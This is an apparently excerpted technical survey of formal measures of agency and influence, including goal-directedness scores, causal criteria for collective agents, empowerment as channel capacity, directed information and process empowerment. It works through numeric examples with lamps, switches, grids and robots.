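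It can also be hard to tell which goal a system has. MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. When they widened the goal area from one square to four, the best policy's score for the real goal fell by half, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. When they searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score barely changed, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to pursue a narrower goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this kind of ambiguity also affects methods that examine a model's internals, which must also distinguish a goal from a more finely specified version of it.

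For safety, the difference between these criteria matters most when conditions change. A high MEG score means that a goal predicts what a system does now. If someone blocks the usual route to that goal, a system that adapts may find another, while the wired toy will fail.

### When do several parts make one agent?

Kenton and colleagues' idea needs some limit on which goals count. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, show why by making the standard of rationality explicit. Their rationality relation lists, for each setting of all the other mechanisms, the policies that a rational agent with a given utility function might adopt. Under best-response rationality, these are the policies with the highest expected utility:

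R(c) = argmax_π E[U | π, c],

where c is the setting of the other mechanisms. A mechanism variable is an agent for U if its policy is on this list in every setting.

If U is constant, every outcome is equally good, so every policy has the highest expected utility and every variable in every model is an agent. Even a rock can be described as maximizing a constant utility, but this description doesn't help us predict what the rock does. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if there are two settings of the other mechanisms in which it behaves differently given the same inputs. This excludes the rock, which behaves the same way in every setting if its inputs are the same.

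The non-triviality condition is still fairly weak. A wooden door that sticks in damp climates behaves differently when its surroundings change, so it would count as a non-trivial agent if we assigned it a constant utility. The condition is therefore more useful when one also specifies a non-constant goal. Kenton and colleagues' terminal arrows exclude the door, because the wood would swell even if the door's position affected nothing.

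The 2026 framework is mainly meant to determine when several agents form a single larger one. It solves a puzzle about actor-critic methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms with two learning parts. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is highest when that estimate matches the reward. Their procedure finds two agents, neither of which has the reward itself as its utility, yet the system as a whole clearly pursues reward. A graph that treats only the critic as an agent also seems reasonable, but an analyst using it would conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world.

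Suppose there are two states, in which the chance of a reward is r₀ = 0.1 and r₁ = 0.9, and let s_a be the chance that action a leads to the better state. The critic's best estimate for each action is

Q(a) = s_a r₁ + (1 − s_a) r₀.

If action 0 leads to the better state 20% of the time and action 1 leads to it 70% of the time, the critic's estimates are 0.26 and 0.66, and the actor chooses action 1. If someone swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic's estimates swap and the actor switches to action 0. If someone swaps the effects but holds the critic's estimates fixed, the actor stays with action 1, because it responds to how its actions affect the world only through those estimates.

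Kenton and colleagues had suggested also describing the pair as a single agent that maximises reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this description is correct using causal abstraction, a method for checking whether a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. The simple model must give the same probabilities as the detailed one after every intervention that both can represent. Replacing the critic's estimates with the formula above leaves a single rule, to choose the action with the higher expected reward. This rule is a best response to the reward. Because the simple model contains no critic, it can't predict what would happen if somebody tampered with the critic's estimates.

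Agents with the same goal don't always form a larger agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and each receives a reward of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing 0 is stable, because neither can do better by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both, so a model that treats the pair as one agent would not predict this outcome. The single-agent model becomes accurate if each agent, when choosing, correctly assumes that the other will respond to its choice.

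In the other direction, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a larger unit can't be a non-trivial agent if none of the mechanisms that make it up respond to anything else, provided that the simple model keeps all the information about the unit's inputs. They describe this as a first step toward a theory of when collective agents can emerge.

Finally, they tested whether countries behave like agents in a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, who vote on how much their own country pollutes. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Under one voting system, each country maximises its citizens' combined utility, and payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly. The prediction error under this system was 95% lower than that of a baseline which assumed that pollution stayed the same. This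 system fits the single-agent model by design, so the 89% reduction when countries adopted the median vote is more informative. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9% higher than the baseline, because a country's preferences depended on who was chosen.

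## How does empowerment measure influence in bits?

Empowerment, the channel capacity introduced earlier, applies to any system that acts, whether or not it has a goal. Klyubin and colleagues define it for a fixed number of steps, n. For an agent in state s it is

E_n(s) = max_{p(a₁…aₙ)} I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₙ | s),

where A₁…Aₙ is a sequence of n actions and Sₙ is the state, or the agent's sensor reading, n steps later.

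The agent chooses the whole sequence in advance, so each sequence counts as one input to the channel. With five possible moves and n = 2, there are 25 inputs. (Later versions let the agent respond to what it sees along the way.) Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent with "free will", whose choice of sequence doesn't depend on anything else in the system. This makes the choice an intervention, so a hidden common cause, like the coin that set both the switch and the lamp, adds nothing to empowerment.

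Empowerment depends on the present state because the same action can have different effects in different states. It also depends on whether the agent knows the state, as in the earlier example of a switch that a coin can reverse. Salge and colleagues report that knowing more about the situation never lowers an agent's average empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death as a state in which all actions have the same effect, so an agent eaten by a predator has an empowerment of 0.

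Because empowerment is a maximum, it doesn't depend on the agent's habits, so an agent that always leaves a working switch on still has 1 bit. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses "effective empowerment" for the information a given set of policies actually sends and "potential empowerment" for the most that any policies could send. "Empowerment" alone means potential empowerment.

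The distribution over actions that achieves the maximum is used only to score the state, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues emphasise, and doesn't predict what the agent will do. Even an agent built to seek empowerment doesn't usually follow this distribution, but moves toward states with high scores. In a 5×5 grid, for example, Ji and colleagues' agent learned to walk to the centre. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) points out that standard empowerment-seeking controllers need two distributions over actions, one for probing what is possible and one for acting.

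### Variety minus noise

For a single step, the mutual information splits into two terms:

I(A;S'|s) = H(S'|s) − H(S'|A,s).

The first term is the variety of outcomes, and the second is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. An agent therefore has high empowerment if it can bring about many outcomes and each action has a predictable result. Belikov (2026) notes in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that the second term is zero in a deterministic world, which leaves only variety.

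Subtracting the second term keeps noise from being counted as control. A randomly drifting particle may end up in many places, but knowing the agent's actions wouldn't help predict where. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) distinguish the diversity an agent can generate intentionally from the diversity caused by randomness in the system.

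For the lamp that follows its switch with probability k, both switch positions leave the same amount of uncertainty, so the choice between them affects only the variety term. That term reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the agent uses each position half the time. If h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, the lamp's empowerment is

E = 1 − h((1 + k)/2).

| k | Variety of outcomes | Uncertainty left when the switch position is known | Empowerment |
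|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.811 bits | 0.189 bits |
| 0.8 | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The lamp's state varies equally in all four cases. At k = 0.5 the switch decides that state half the time, yet empowerment is less than a fifth of a bit. Someone who sees the lamp lit can't tell whether the switch or the coin lit it, so the lamp's state is weak evidence of what the agent did.

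### A switch that works half the time

Choosing uniformly between actions isn't always best, as the worn fan switch showed. Its "on" setting starts the fan only half the time. If the agent chooses "on" with probability q, the fan therefore runs with probability q/2, and each "on" leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information is

I(q) = h(q/2) − q.

To find the maximum, we set the slope to zero:

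½ log₂[(1 − q/2) / (q/2)] = 1.

The ratio in brackets must be 4, so the fan stands still four times as often as it runs. This gives q/2 = 0.2 and q = 0.4, and the capacity is h(0.2) − 0.4 = 0.322 bits.

Ji and colleagues use the same channel to criticise skill-learning methods that choose uniformly from a fixed list of skills. With two skills, this gives at most 0.311 bits here, only about 3% below the channel's maximum. A simple way to avoid this loss is to draw each skill's label uniformly from a continuous range, so that the policy can assign 40% of the range to "on".

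With many actions, solving for the best distribution by hand is impractical. The usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto invented independently in 1972. It starts with some distribution p(a), often uniform, and repeats two steps. First, it calculates for each action how much the resulting outcomes differ from the average:

d(a) = Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) log₂ [ p(s'|s,a) / p(s'|s) ].

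Then it shifts probability toward the actions with more distinctive outcomes:

new p(a) = p(a) 2^d(a) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average of d(a) under p(a) is the current estimate of empowerment.

For the fan, the algorithm starts with "on" and "off" at 50% each, so the fan is motionless 75% of the time. "Off" always leaves it motionless, so d(off) = log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415. For "on", d is ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) = 0.208. The new weights are 0.5 × 2^0.415 = 0.667 for "off" and 0.5 × 2^0.208 = 0.577 for "on". Dividing each weight by their sum gives "on" a probability of 46.4%.

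| Updates made | Probability of "on" | d(off) | d(on) | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 bits |
| 1 | 46.4% | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 bits |
| 2 | 44.1% | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 bits |
| 3 | 42.6% | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 bits |
| Limit | 40.0% | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 bits |

At the limit the two values of d are equal, so shifting probability either way brings no gain. Before that, the capacity lies between the estimate and the largest d, and the algorithm can stop when these two bounds are close enough. The starting distribution must give every action some probability, because the updates are multiplications and an action that starts at zero stays there.

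### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world with finitely many states, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps:

E_n(s) = log₂ |R_n(s)|,

where R_n(s) is the set of those states. The proof has three steps:

1. Each action sequence leads to exactly one final state, so H(Sₙ|A₁…Aₙ,s) = 0. The mutual information is then just the variety term, H(Sₙ|s).
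2. The final state is always in R_n(s), and no distribution over |R_n(s)| possibilities has an entropy above log₂ |R_n(s)|.
3. The agent can achieve this value. It picks one action sequence for each reachable state and chooses uniformly among the picked sequences, which makes every reachable state equally likely.

Extra routes to the same state add nothing to empowerment, and doubling the number of reachable states adds 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues considered an agent that can stay put or move one square in any of four directions on an open grid. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares. With n = 5, it has 3,125 action sequences but only 61 reachable squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits.

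In a 10×10 maze, an agent's five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits, where it could reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits, where it could reach 46. Ten-step empowerment was generally higher in squares that were closer, on average, to the rest of the maze, even though the calculation covers only the next ten steps.

### How far ahead, and which results?

A short horizon can miss influence altogether. In an example from Belikov, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. The environment always shows 0 after the first choice. After the second, it shows 1 if the choices differed and 0 if they matched. If the agent makes both choices at random, neither choice alone gives any information about the final result, but together they determine it, so the two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

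If the horizon is too long, empowerment can be the same in every state. In 100 steps, an agent could get from any square of the 10×10 maze to any other, so every square would have an empowerment of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, and the measure would give the agent no reason to prefer one square to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-powerful agent sees no structure in the world. The amount of computation required also limits the horizon. As *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes, each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of actions. With five actions, ten steps give almost 10 million sequences.

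The choice of output variable can matter as much as the horizon. Klyubin and colleagues added a box to the open grid and varied whether the agent could push it and whether it could see it:

| Box | Agent's sensor | Five-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Own position, with or without the box's | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box |
| Pushable | Own position only | 5.93 bits everywhere |
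| Pushable | Own position and the box's | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |

A fixed box blocks some paths, and seeing it makes no difference because the agent can't move it. When the box is pushable, the agent's physical abilities are the same in both rows of the table, but seeing the box raises the maximum from 61 distinguishable results to about 220, because two routes to the same square may leave the box in different places.

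If several reachable states look the same to the agent, it has less empowerment over its observations than over the states. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that in a deterministic world the two are equal only if the relevant final states all look different. Researchers can also leave out parts of the state deliberately, as in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), where the designer chooses which parts count because an agent may not need to control all of them.

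Sensor noise also lowers empowerment. Suppose the lamp always obeys the switch, but the agent's camera misreports the lamp one time in ten. Empowerment is then 0.531 bits, the same as for the k = 0.8 lamp seen without sensor noise. An unreliable switch and an unreliable camera need different repairs, but the empowerment value alone doesn't show which is at fault.

Measuring only the final reading also leaves out what happens before it. The lamp's earlier states have no effect on its current one, so only the last of ten actions affects the last reading, and at k = 0.8 the ten-step empowerment is still 0.531 bits. Klyubin and colleagues allow other outputs, including the whole series of readings, which gives 5.31 bits for the same ten actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the whole trajectory and report bits per window of time, not per step. An empowerment figure is therefore hard to interpret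 without its horizon and output. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) includes both in its notation, Emp(s₀; H, f), where H is the horizon and f selects the output.

### Actual empowerment and the agent's estimate

An agent's actual empowerment depends on its body and its surroundings. To calculate the value itself, the agent has to use its own model of the world, and Salge and colleagues point out that errors in the model will distort the result. An agent that believes its dummy switch works perfectly will calculate 1 bit when the true value is 0, while one that hasn't discovered that its switch works will underestimate its empowerment.

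Small samples tend to make the estimate too high. Suppose an agent tries "on" once and "off" once with a dummy switch, and treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Half the time, the lamp is lit in one trial and dark in the other, and the agent concludes that it has 1 bit of empowerment. Otherwise it concludes that it has none, so its average estimate is 0.5 bits. The error can be worse with many possible sensor readings, because each action may appear to have a unique outcome. The estimate then reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions, in every state.

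This difference matters when someone uses empowerment to assess a system from outside. The agent's own estimate helps explain its choices, which depend on what it believes. An assessor needs to know the true dynamics to find out what the agent could actually do.

### Why continuous worlds can give infinite values

Suppose a dial sets a lamp to any brightness between 0 and 1, and a perfect sensor reads the brightness exactly. An agent using ten settings could send log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A thousand settings would give about 10 bits, and a million about 20. The number of settings has no limit, so the capacity is infinite. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can be infinite even if all the states the agent can reach lie within an arbitrarily small region.

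A continuous range can be divided into bins, but the result then depends on where the boundaries fall. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with its position rounded to the nearest whole number. Suppose it can step left, step right or stay. Starting from 1.0, every option rounds to 1, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Starting from 1.5, it can end up at 1 or 2, so its empowerment is 1 bit. The line is the same everywhere, so the difference comes entirely from the rounding. Bins are reasonable only if they match what the agent's sensors can distinguish.

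A more common repair is to add noise and limit the size of the actions. If the sensor reading is the action plus Gaussian noise, the capacity is

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N),

where P is the largest allowed average of the squared action and N is the variance of the noise. The capacity is 1 bit when P/N = 3, 2 bits when it is 15, and 3 bits when it is 63. Both limits are necessary, because the capacity grows without bound as N approaches zero or as P increases.

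Tiomkin and colleagues extend this formula to systems with many dimensions. They assume the actions are small enough that their effects are approximately linear, then split those effects into independent directions that each behave like the channel above. The best strategy puts more power into the directions where actions have a larger effect, and may ignore the weakest ones. Empowerment is therefore related to how sensitive a system is to small pushes. In simulations, a controller that sought high empowerment balanced an inverted pendulum without any reward for doing so. The pendulum is unstable near the upright position, so a weak push there can greatly change where it goes next.

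Real sensors and motors are noisy, so this repair is plausible for robots. In a simulation without natural noise, however, the designer has to choose N, and the number of bits depends on that choice.

Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, avoid choosing a noise level by changing the definition. If the added noise is the same in every state, so is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. This uncertainty doesn't affect which states have the highest empowerment, so they drop that term and keep only the variety of outcomes. For a deterministic continuous system, this gives the logarithm of the volume the agent can reach.

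Daubt and Redder tested this in a simulation where a drone had to fly past an obstacle to a target. The drone's reward for approaching the target was multiplied by a term that grew with the volume it could reach without a collision. On 100 maps, the drone with the strongest safety setting succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 82% for a drone with only the ordinary reward. It took an average of 7.6 seconds to clear the obstacle, while the ordinary drone took 6.6. They didn't compare the method with other safety methods.

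The new quantity no longer measures how many bits the agent could send. Its value depends on the unit of length. An area of 1 square metre scores 0, while the same area expressed as 10,000 square centimetres scores 13.3, so only differences between states are meaningful. Daubt and Redder suggest that their method also extends to systems with randomness, but measuring only the variety of outcomes would then count noise as influence, giving the lamp a full bit at k = 0.

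## Which actions count as ones the agent can carry out?

Empowerment is a maximum over an agent's possible actions, so its value depends on which actions the modeler allows. For example, an agent in the corner of a grid can try to move up, down, left or right but can't choose to stay put, and walls block two of the four moves. If a blocked move leaves the agent where it is, one step can end in three squares, and the agent's one-step empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. If the modeler disallows blocked moves, one step can end in only two squares, and empowerment is 1 bit.

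| Agent's position | Blocked moves leave it in place | No blocked moves on the list | "Stay" added, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1.585 bits | 1 bit | 1.585 bits |
| Edge | 2 bits | 1.585 bits | 2 bits |
| Away from the walls | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2.322 bits |

Walls block the agent in both models, but bumping into one lets the agent wait for a step. An agent that has to move every step alternates between black and white squares, as if on a chessboard, so in two steps from the corner it can reach only four squares, compared with six if it can bump into walls. The rule can also change behaviour. An agent that seeks one-step empowerment gains 0.415 bits by moving from an edge to the open floor if it can't bump into walls, but gains nothing if it can.

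Papers differ in which actions they give the agent. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) uses a grid with four moves and no "stay" action. The grid in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* includes a "stay" action, and blocked moves leave the agent in place.

Duplicate actions add nothing to empowerment. In the corner, the two blocked moves have the same effect, so four actions produce three results. Merging two actions that have the same probability distribution over outcomes leaves the mutual information unchanged. An action such as "toss a coin, then press on or off" also adds nothing, because the agent can already press each button half the time. Duplicates do affect measures that assume the agent chooses uniformly among its actions, as in the example of the hundred buttons, only one of which opened a door.

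The list of actions must also exclude anything the agent doesn't choose. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* describes a system in which an external schedule sets the next state and the agent's actions have no effect. The agent's empowerment is 0 bits, but a model that treats the schedule as the agent's action gives 1 bit. A system with only one action has 0 bits of empowerment over any number of steps, however much its state changes.

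### What the agent can afford

An action may be on the list and still be out of reach because the agent lacks the energy or money for it. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* handles this with a measure called feasible empowerment. Each action a has a cost c(a), and the agent starts in state s₀ with a budget r(s₀). The measure is the usual channel capacity, but the input can only be a sequence of H actions whose total cost fits the starting budget:

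c(a₁) + … + c(a_H) ≤ r(s₀).

Suppose an agent in a long corridor has three steps. Moving left or right costs one unit of energy, and staying put is free.

| Starting budget | Positions it can reach | Feasible empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 3 | 1.585 bits |
| 2 | 5 | 2.322 bits |
| 3 or more | 7 | 2.807 bits |

Energy beyond three units makes no difference here, because the agent runs out of time first.

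The rule checks the budget only at the start, which can make the result too low. If the agent has one unit of energy and the square to its right contains a battery with two more, it can reach five positions, but the rule counts only three because it excludes sequences that need more energy than the starting budget. The result can also be too high if the agent might lose energy along the way. The paper acknowledges both kinds of error and presents the rule as a simple approximation.

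Even when an agent has the resources for the same actions, those actions may give it different amounts of empowerment. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent moves left or right around a ring. In one version, the effect of a move depends on when the agent makes it, so "right, then left" and "left, then right" tend to lead to different places. Median one-step empowerment is 1.05 bits whether or not timing matters, but median two-step empowerment is 1.66 bits when it does and 1.12 bits when it doesn't. In another experiment, actions use no resources, but the agent's skill varies, which changes how reliably its moves work. Median two-step empowerment rises from 0.73 bits at the lowest skill level to 1.34 bits at the highest.

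These calculations assume that the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions at the start, which is called open-loop behaviour. In closed-loop behaviour, the agent responds to what it observes along the way.

### A lamp with unknown wiring

An earlier example had a switch whose effect a coin could reverse. Suppose instead that an electrician has wired a lamp either normally or in reverse, with equal probability. The agent sets the switch once. There are four ways to do this without using chance:

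| Policy | Must see the wiring first? | Chance the lamp is lit |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | No | 50% |
| Always off | No | 50% |
| On if normal, off if reversed | Yes | 100% |
| Off if normal, on if reversed | Yes | 0% |

An agent that can't see the wiring has only the first two policies, and choosing between them gives 0 bits about the lamp's final state. With the same body and switch, an agent that sees the wiring first can also use the last two policies, and choosing between those gives 1 bit.

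The actions an agent can execute therefore depend on what it knows. An executable action here is an action or policy that the agent can carry out from its present state, given its body, resources, memory and observations. Both agents can execute "set the switch to on", but only the agent that has seen the wiring can execute "light the lamp".

An agent with partial knowledge can have partial control. If its wiring diagram is right nine times in ten, it succeeds in turning the lamp on or off 90% of the time and has 0.531 bits of control over the final state. If it forgets the diagram before reaching the switch, its control falls back to 0 bits.

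The agent can also find out for itself which switch position lights the lamp. If it can see the lamp and use the switch twice, it can try one position, look at the result and change the position if necessary. This gives it full control of the lamp's final state. No fixed sequence of two switch positions gives it that control, because a fixed sequence can determine whether the lamp changes between the two steps, but not whether it ends up lit.

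*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* gives another example, with food sources in opposite corners of a 5×5 grid. The agent can tell whether a source contains food only when standing at it, because its readings elsewhere are no better than chance. From the middle of the grid, it can execute "go to the nearest source", but not "go straight to a source that has food" unless it already knows which one does.

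### Separating influence from response

Once an agent responds to what it sees, the mutual information between its actions and observations no longer measures only its influence. Suppose a lamp is lit or dark at random at each step, and the agent always sets a disconnected switch to match the lamp's previous state. Over two steps, the second switch position matches the first lamp state, so the actions and observations share 1 bit of information even though the agent has no influence on the lamp.

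The information theorist James Massey introduced directed information in 1990 to separate the two directions:

I(A₁:ₙ → O₁:ₙ) = Σᵢ I(A₁:ᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁:ᵢ₋₁).

A₁:ᵢ is the agent's first i actions, and action Aᵢ comes just before observation Oᵢ. Each term is the information the actions so far give about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations give. For the agent with the dummy switch, every term is zero.

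Abel and colleagues use a conservation law in which the mutual information between the action and observation sequences equals the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from observations to later actions. For the agent with the dummy switch, this is 1 = 0 + 1. They base their measure of plasticity on the last term, the directed information from observations to later actions.

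Directed information can still be misleading if a hidden factor drives both the actions and the observations, as the coin did with the switch and the lamp. Abel and colleagues exclude this by defining an agent as a rule that gives the probability of each action from the history of actions and observations. Any further randomness in its choices is then independent of the environment.

Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, used directed information to extend empowerment to agents that respond to feedback. The closed-loop version is

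E(Λ) = max_{λ∈Λ} I(A₁:ₙ → O₁:ₙ),

where Λ is a set of possible agents and λ is one of them.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this form too, with the whole sequence of states as the output. They call it the "most generous" choice of influence measure and point out that it is always at least as large as the open-loop version and the version that counts only the final state. In an open grid with four moves, for example, two steps can lead to nine squares along 16 different paths, so counting only final states gives 3.17 bits and counting whole paths gives 4 bits.

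Responding to feedback doesn't always increase the maximum. For the k = 0.8 lamp, the maximum over ten steps is 5.31 bits whether or not the agent watches the lamp, because earlier results don't change what the switch does next.

Directed information also doesn't show whether an agent can choose the final outcome. In a two-step version of the wiring example, the first action does nothing, and the first observation shows the wiring. The second action sets the switch, and the second observation shows the lamp. If the agent chooses between the switch positions at random, the directed information is 1 bit even if the agent ignores the wiring, because anyone who knows the wiring and sees the lamp can work out which position the agent chose.

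Capdepuy's thesis identifies two ways in which information about the environment can raise empowerment. The agent can distinguish the effects of its actions better, and it can choose actions that suit the situation. An agent that ignores the wiring when it sets the switch gets only the first benefit. The agent needs the second benefit to control whether the lamp ends up lit, but the maximum directed information is 1 bit with or without it.

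### Does the general measure include the original one?

Directed information covers two sequences of equal length that start at the first step. Abel and colleagues generalise it so that one can ask, for example, how much an agent's actions on Monday influenced what it observed on Friday. For actions from step a to step b and observations from step c to step d, they define

I(A_{a:b} → O_{c:d}) = Σᵢ I(A_{a:min(b,i)}; Oᵢ | A_{1:a−1}, O_{1:i−1}),

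where i runs from the larger of a and c up to d. Conditioning on the actions before step a prevents their effects from counting as effects of the later ones. The measure is zero if all the actions come after the observations. One can also split either period into parts and add up the results.

Empowerment is then the largest value that any agent in the set Λ can achieve. The set can reflect the shape of a robot's body or limits on its memory and computing power. Removing agents from the set never raises empowerment, but may leave it unchanged, for example if the only loss is a duplicate action. The set can also be restricted to agents that never choose an action that would exceed their remaining budget. This would handle the battery in the corridor correctly, because the restriction applies at every step.

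The grid corner has two values because blocked moves can be treated as a limit on the environment or on the agent. If walls in the environment stop the move, the agent can still wait by bumping into them. Removing blocked moves from the list of actions restricts Λ, which limits the agent, so it can no longer wait.

Abel and colleagues state that their measure reduces to Klyubin and colleagues' original one when Λ contains only open-loop agents and both periods cover all n steps. The wiring example shows that this isn't true in general. They write the original measure as the information that the actions give about the last observation alone. For open-loop agents in the two-step example, that is

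I(A₁, A₂; O₂) = 0 bits,

because either switch position leaves the lamp lit half the time. The maximum directed information is

I(A₁; O₁) + I(A₁, A₂; O₂ | O₁) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

The proof correctly shows that, for open-loop agents, directed information equals the mutual information between the actions and all the observations. It then treats this as the original measure, which uses only the last observation. The difference between the two is

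I(A₁:ₙ; O₁:ₙ) − I(A₁:ₙ; Oₙ) = I(A₁:ₙ; O₁:ₙ₋₁ | Oₙ),

which is what the earlier observations add about the actions once the last one is known. In the wiring example, seeing the lamp alone leaves the switch position unknown, and the earlier observation of the wiring supplies the missing bit.

The statement holds when the difference is zero for an action distribution that achieves the larger maximum. This is always true for a single step, and also true if the agent sees nothing informative until the end or if the last observation includes a record of all the earlier ones. The two measures also agree if the original measure's output is the whole series of observations, which Klyubin and colleagues allowed. Restricting the general measure to the last observation doesn't solve the problem, because the measure still conditions on the earlier ones and still gives 1 bit in the wiring example.

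### Crossing a windy bridge

Tiomkin and colleagues developed another closed-loop measure for situations where an agent has to correct its course. In their main example, a narrow bridge three squares long leads to a large open area. The bridge has water on both sides, and an agent that falls in can do nothing more. At each step, the wind may push the agent to a random neighbouring square.

Open-loop empowerment falls as the agent approaches the middle of the bridge, because many fixed sequences of moves end in the water. An agent that always moves toward higher empowerment therefore stays on the near side. An agent that can see where the wind has pushed it could often correct its course and reach the open area.

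The new measure, process empowerment, takes this into account:

E_PR(s₀) = max_π I(S_{T+1}; S₁:T, A₀:T | s₀).

Process empowerment is a maximum over policies that can respond to everything observed so far. Its input is the actions A₀ to A_T and the intermediate states S₁ to S_T, and its output is the final state. On the windy bridge, process empowerment rises steadily toward the open area, which gives the agent a reason to cross. Without wind, it equals open-loop empowerment, because the actions already determine the intermediate states.

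In a second experiment, the agent had to travel along a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle in the middle. It combined a simple plan to keep moving right with a tendency to move toward higher empowerment. Without noise, the agent got around the obstacle using either measure of empowerment. When random movements replaced its chosen ones 20% of the time, it got around the obstacle only when using process empowerment.

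Process empowerment can be positive even when the agent has no influence. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a lamp is lit at the first step, and the lamp then stays that way. The agent can only flip a switch that does nothing. The lamp's state after the first step fully predicts its final state, so process empowerment is 1 bit, while the directed information from the agent's actions is 0.

Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, process empowerment, includes the effects of noise. They suggest a version that counts only the actions as input while still letting them respond to observations, but they don't yet have an equally convenient algorithm for it. The experiments show that process empowerment is a useful guide in noisy places. However, it exceeds open-loop empowerment partly because it counts the intermediate states as input, so the gap doesn't measure how much control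 the agent gains by responding to observations.

### Potential and effective empowerment

Ji and colleagues take a different approach and treat whole policies as the input. Each policy is a skill with a label z, and it can respond to what the agent observes. For a given family of skills π, effective empowerment is the information that the label gives about a later state:

E_eff(π, s₀) = I(Z; S₊ | s₀).

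Z is a label drawn uniformly at random. S₊ is the state at a random future time, with nearer times more likely, so the measure doesn't depend on one fixed number of steps. Potential empowerment is again the maximum, here over all families of skills.

In the wiring example, we can take the lamp's final state as the output. An agent that can see the wiring might have two skills, "always on" and "always off". Its effective empowerment is then 0, because which skill it uses doesn't affect how often the lamp is lit. If its skills are instead "light the lamp" and "darken the lamp", its effective empowerment is 1 bit. Potential empowerment is 1 bit in both cases. Effective empowerment may therefore be low because the agent hasn't learned useful skills, rather than because its situation offers little control.

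Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. The robot increases its potential empowerment by climbing to the top, where it has many routes available. It needs skills that take it down different routes to achieve high effective empowerment from there.

### Why a predictable agent scores zero

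Potential empowerment can be read as the power an agent has, but effective empowerment can miss power that the agent exercises. Actions that never vary in a given situation send no information, however large their effects, as with the working switch that was always on.

Directed information is zero for a deterministic policy because every term in its sum is zero. The policy computes each action from earlier observations, so once those observations are known, the actions are known too and can't provide any further information about the next observation.

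Four agents in the two-step wiring example show how little directed information may reveal about an agent's effect:

| What the agent does after seeing the wiring | Directed information | Chance the lamp is lit |
|---|---|---|
| Always sets the switch to "on" | 0 bits | 50% |
| Always lights the lamp | 0 bits | 100% |
| Tosses a coin to choose the switch position | 1 bit | 50% |
| Tosses a coin to decide whether to light or darken the lamp | 1 bit | 50% |

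The agent that always lights the lamp has complete control and uses it every time, yet it has the same directed information as the agent that ignores the wiring. If the first agent made a mistake one time in ten, its directed information would rise to 0.47 bits.

This is a practical problem when monitoring trained systems. After training, many reinforcement learning agents always choose the action they estimate to be best. The directed information from such an agent's actions is zero, even if the agent determines everything that happens around it. Random exploration during training can raise the directed information without giving the agent more control.

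Determinism also affects which agents the set of possible agents, Λ, should include in Abel and colleagues' definition. Suppose Λ contains only two agents, one that always turns a working lamp on and one that always turns it off. Each generates 0 bits, so the maximum over the set is 0 bits, even though the choice between them fully determines whether the lamp is lit. Λ must also contain an agent that chooses between the two at random to get the correct value of 1 bit. Ji and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because the random label makes the choice between policies part of the input. The family of skills can therefore send information even if each skill is deterministic.

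Measuring the power an agent exercises requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if it had acted differently. The agent that always lights the lamp raises the chance of light from 50% to 100% compared with one that leaves the switch on regardless of the wiring, but from 0% to 100% compared with one that always darkens the lamp. The size of the effect depends on the chosen alternative, which directed information doesn't specify.

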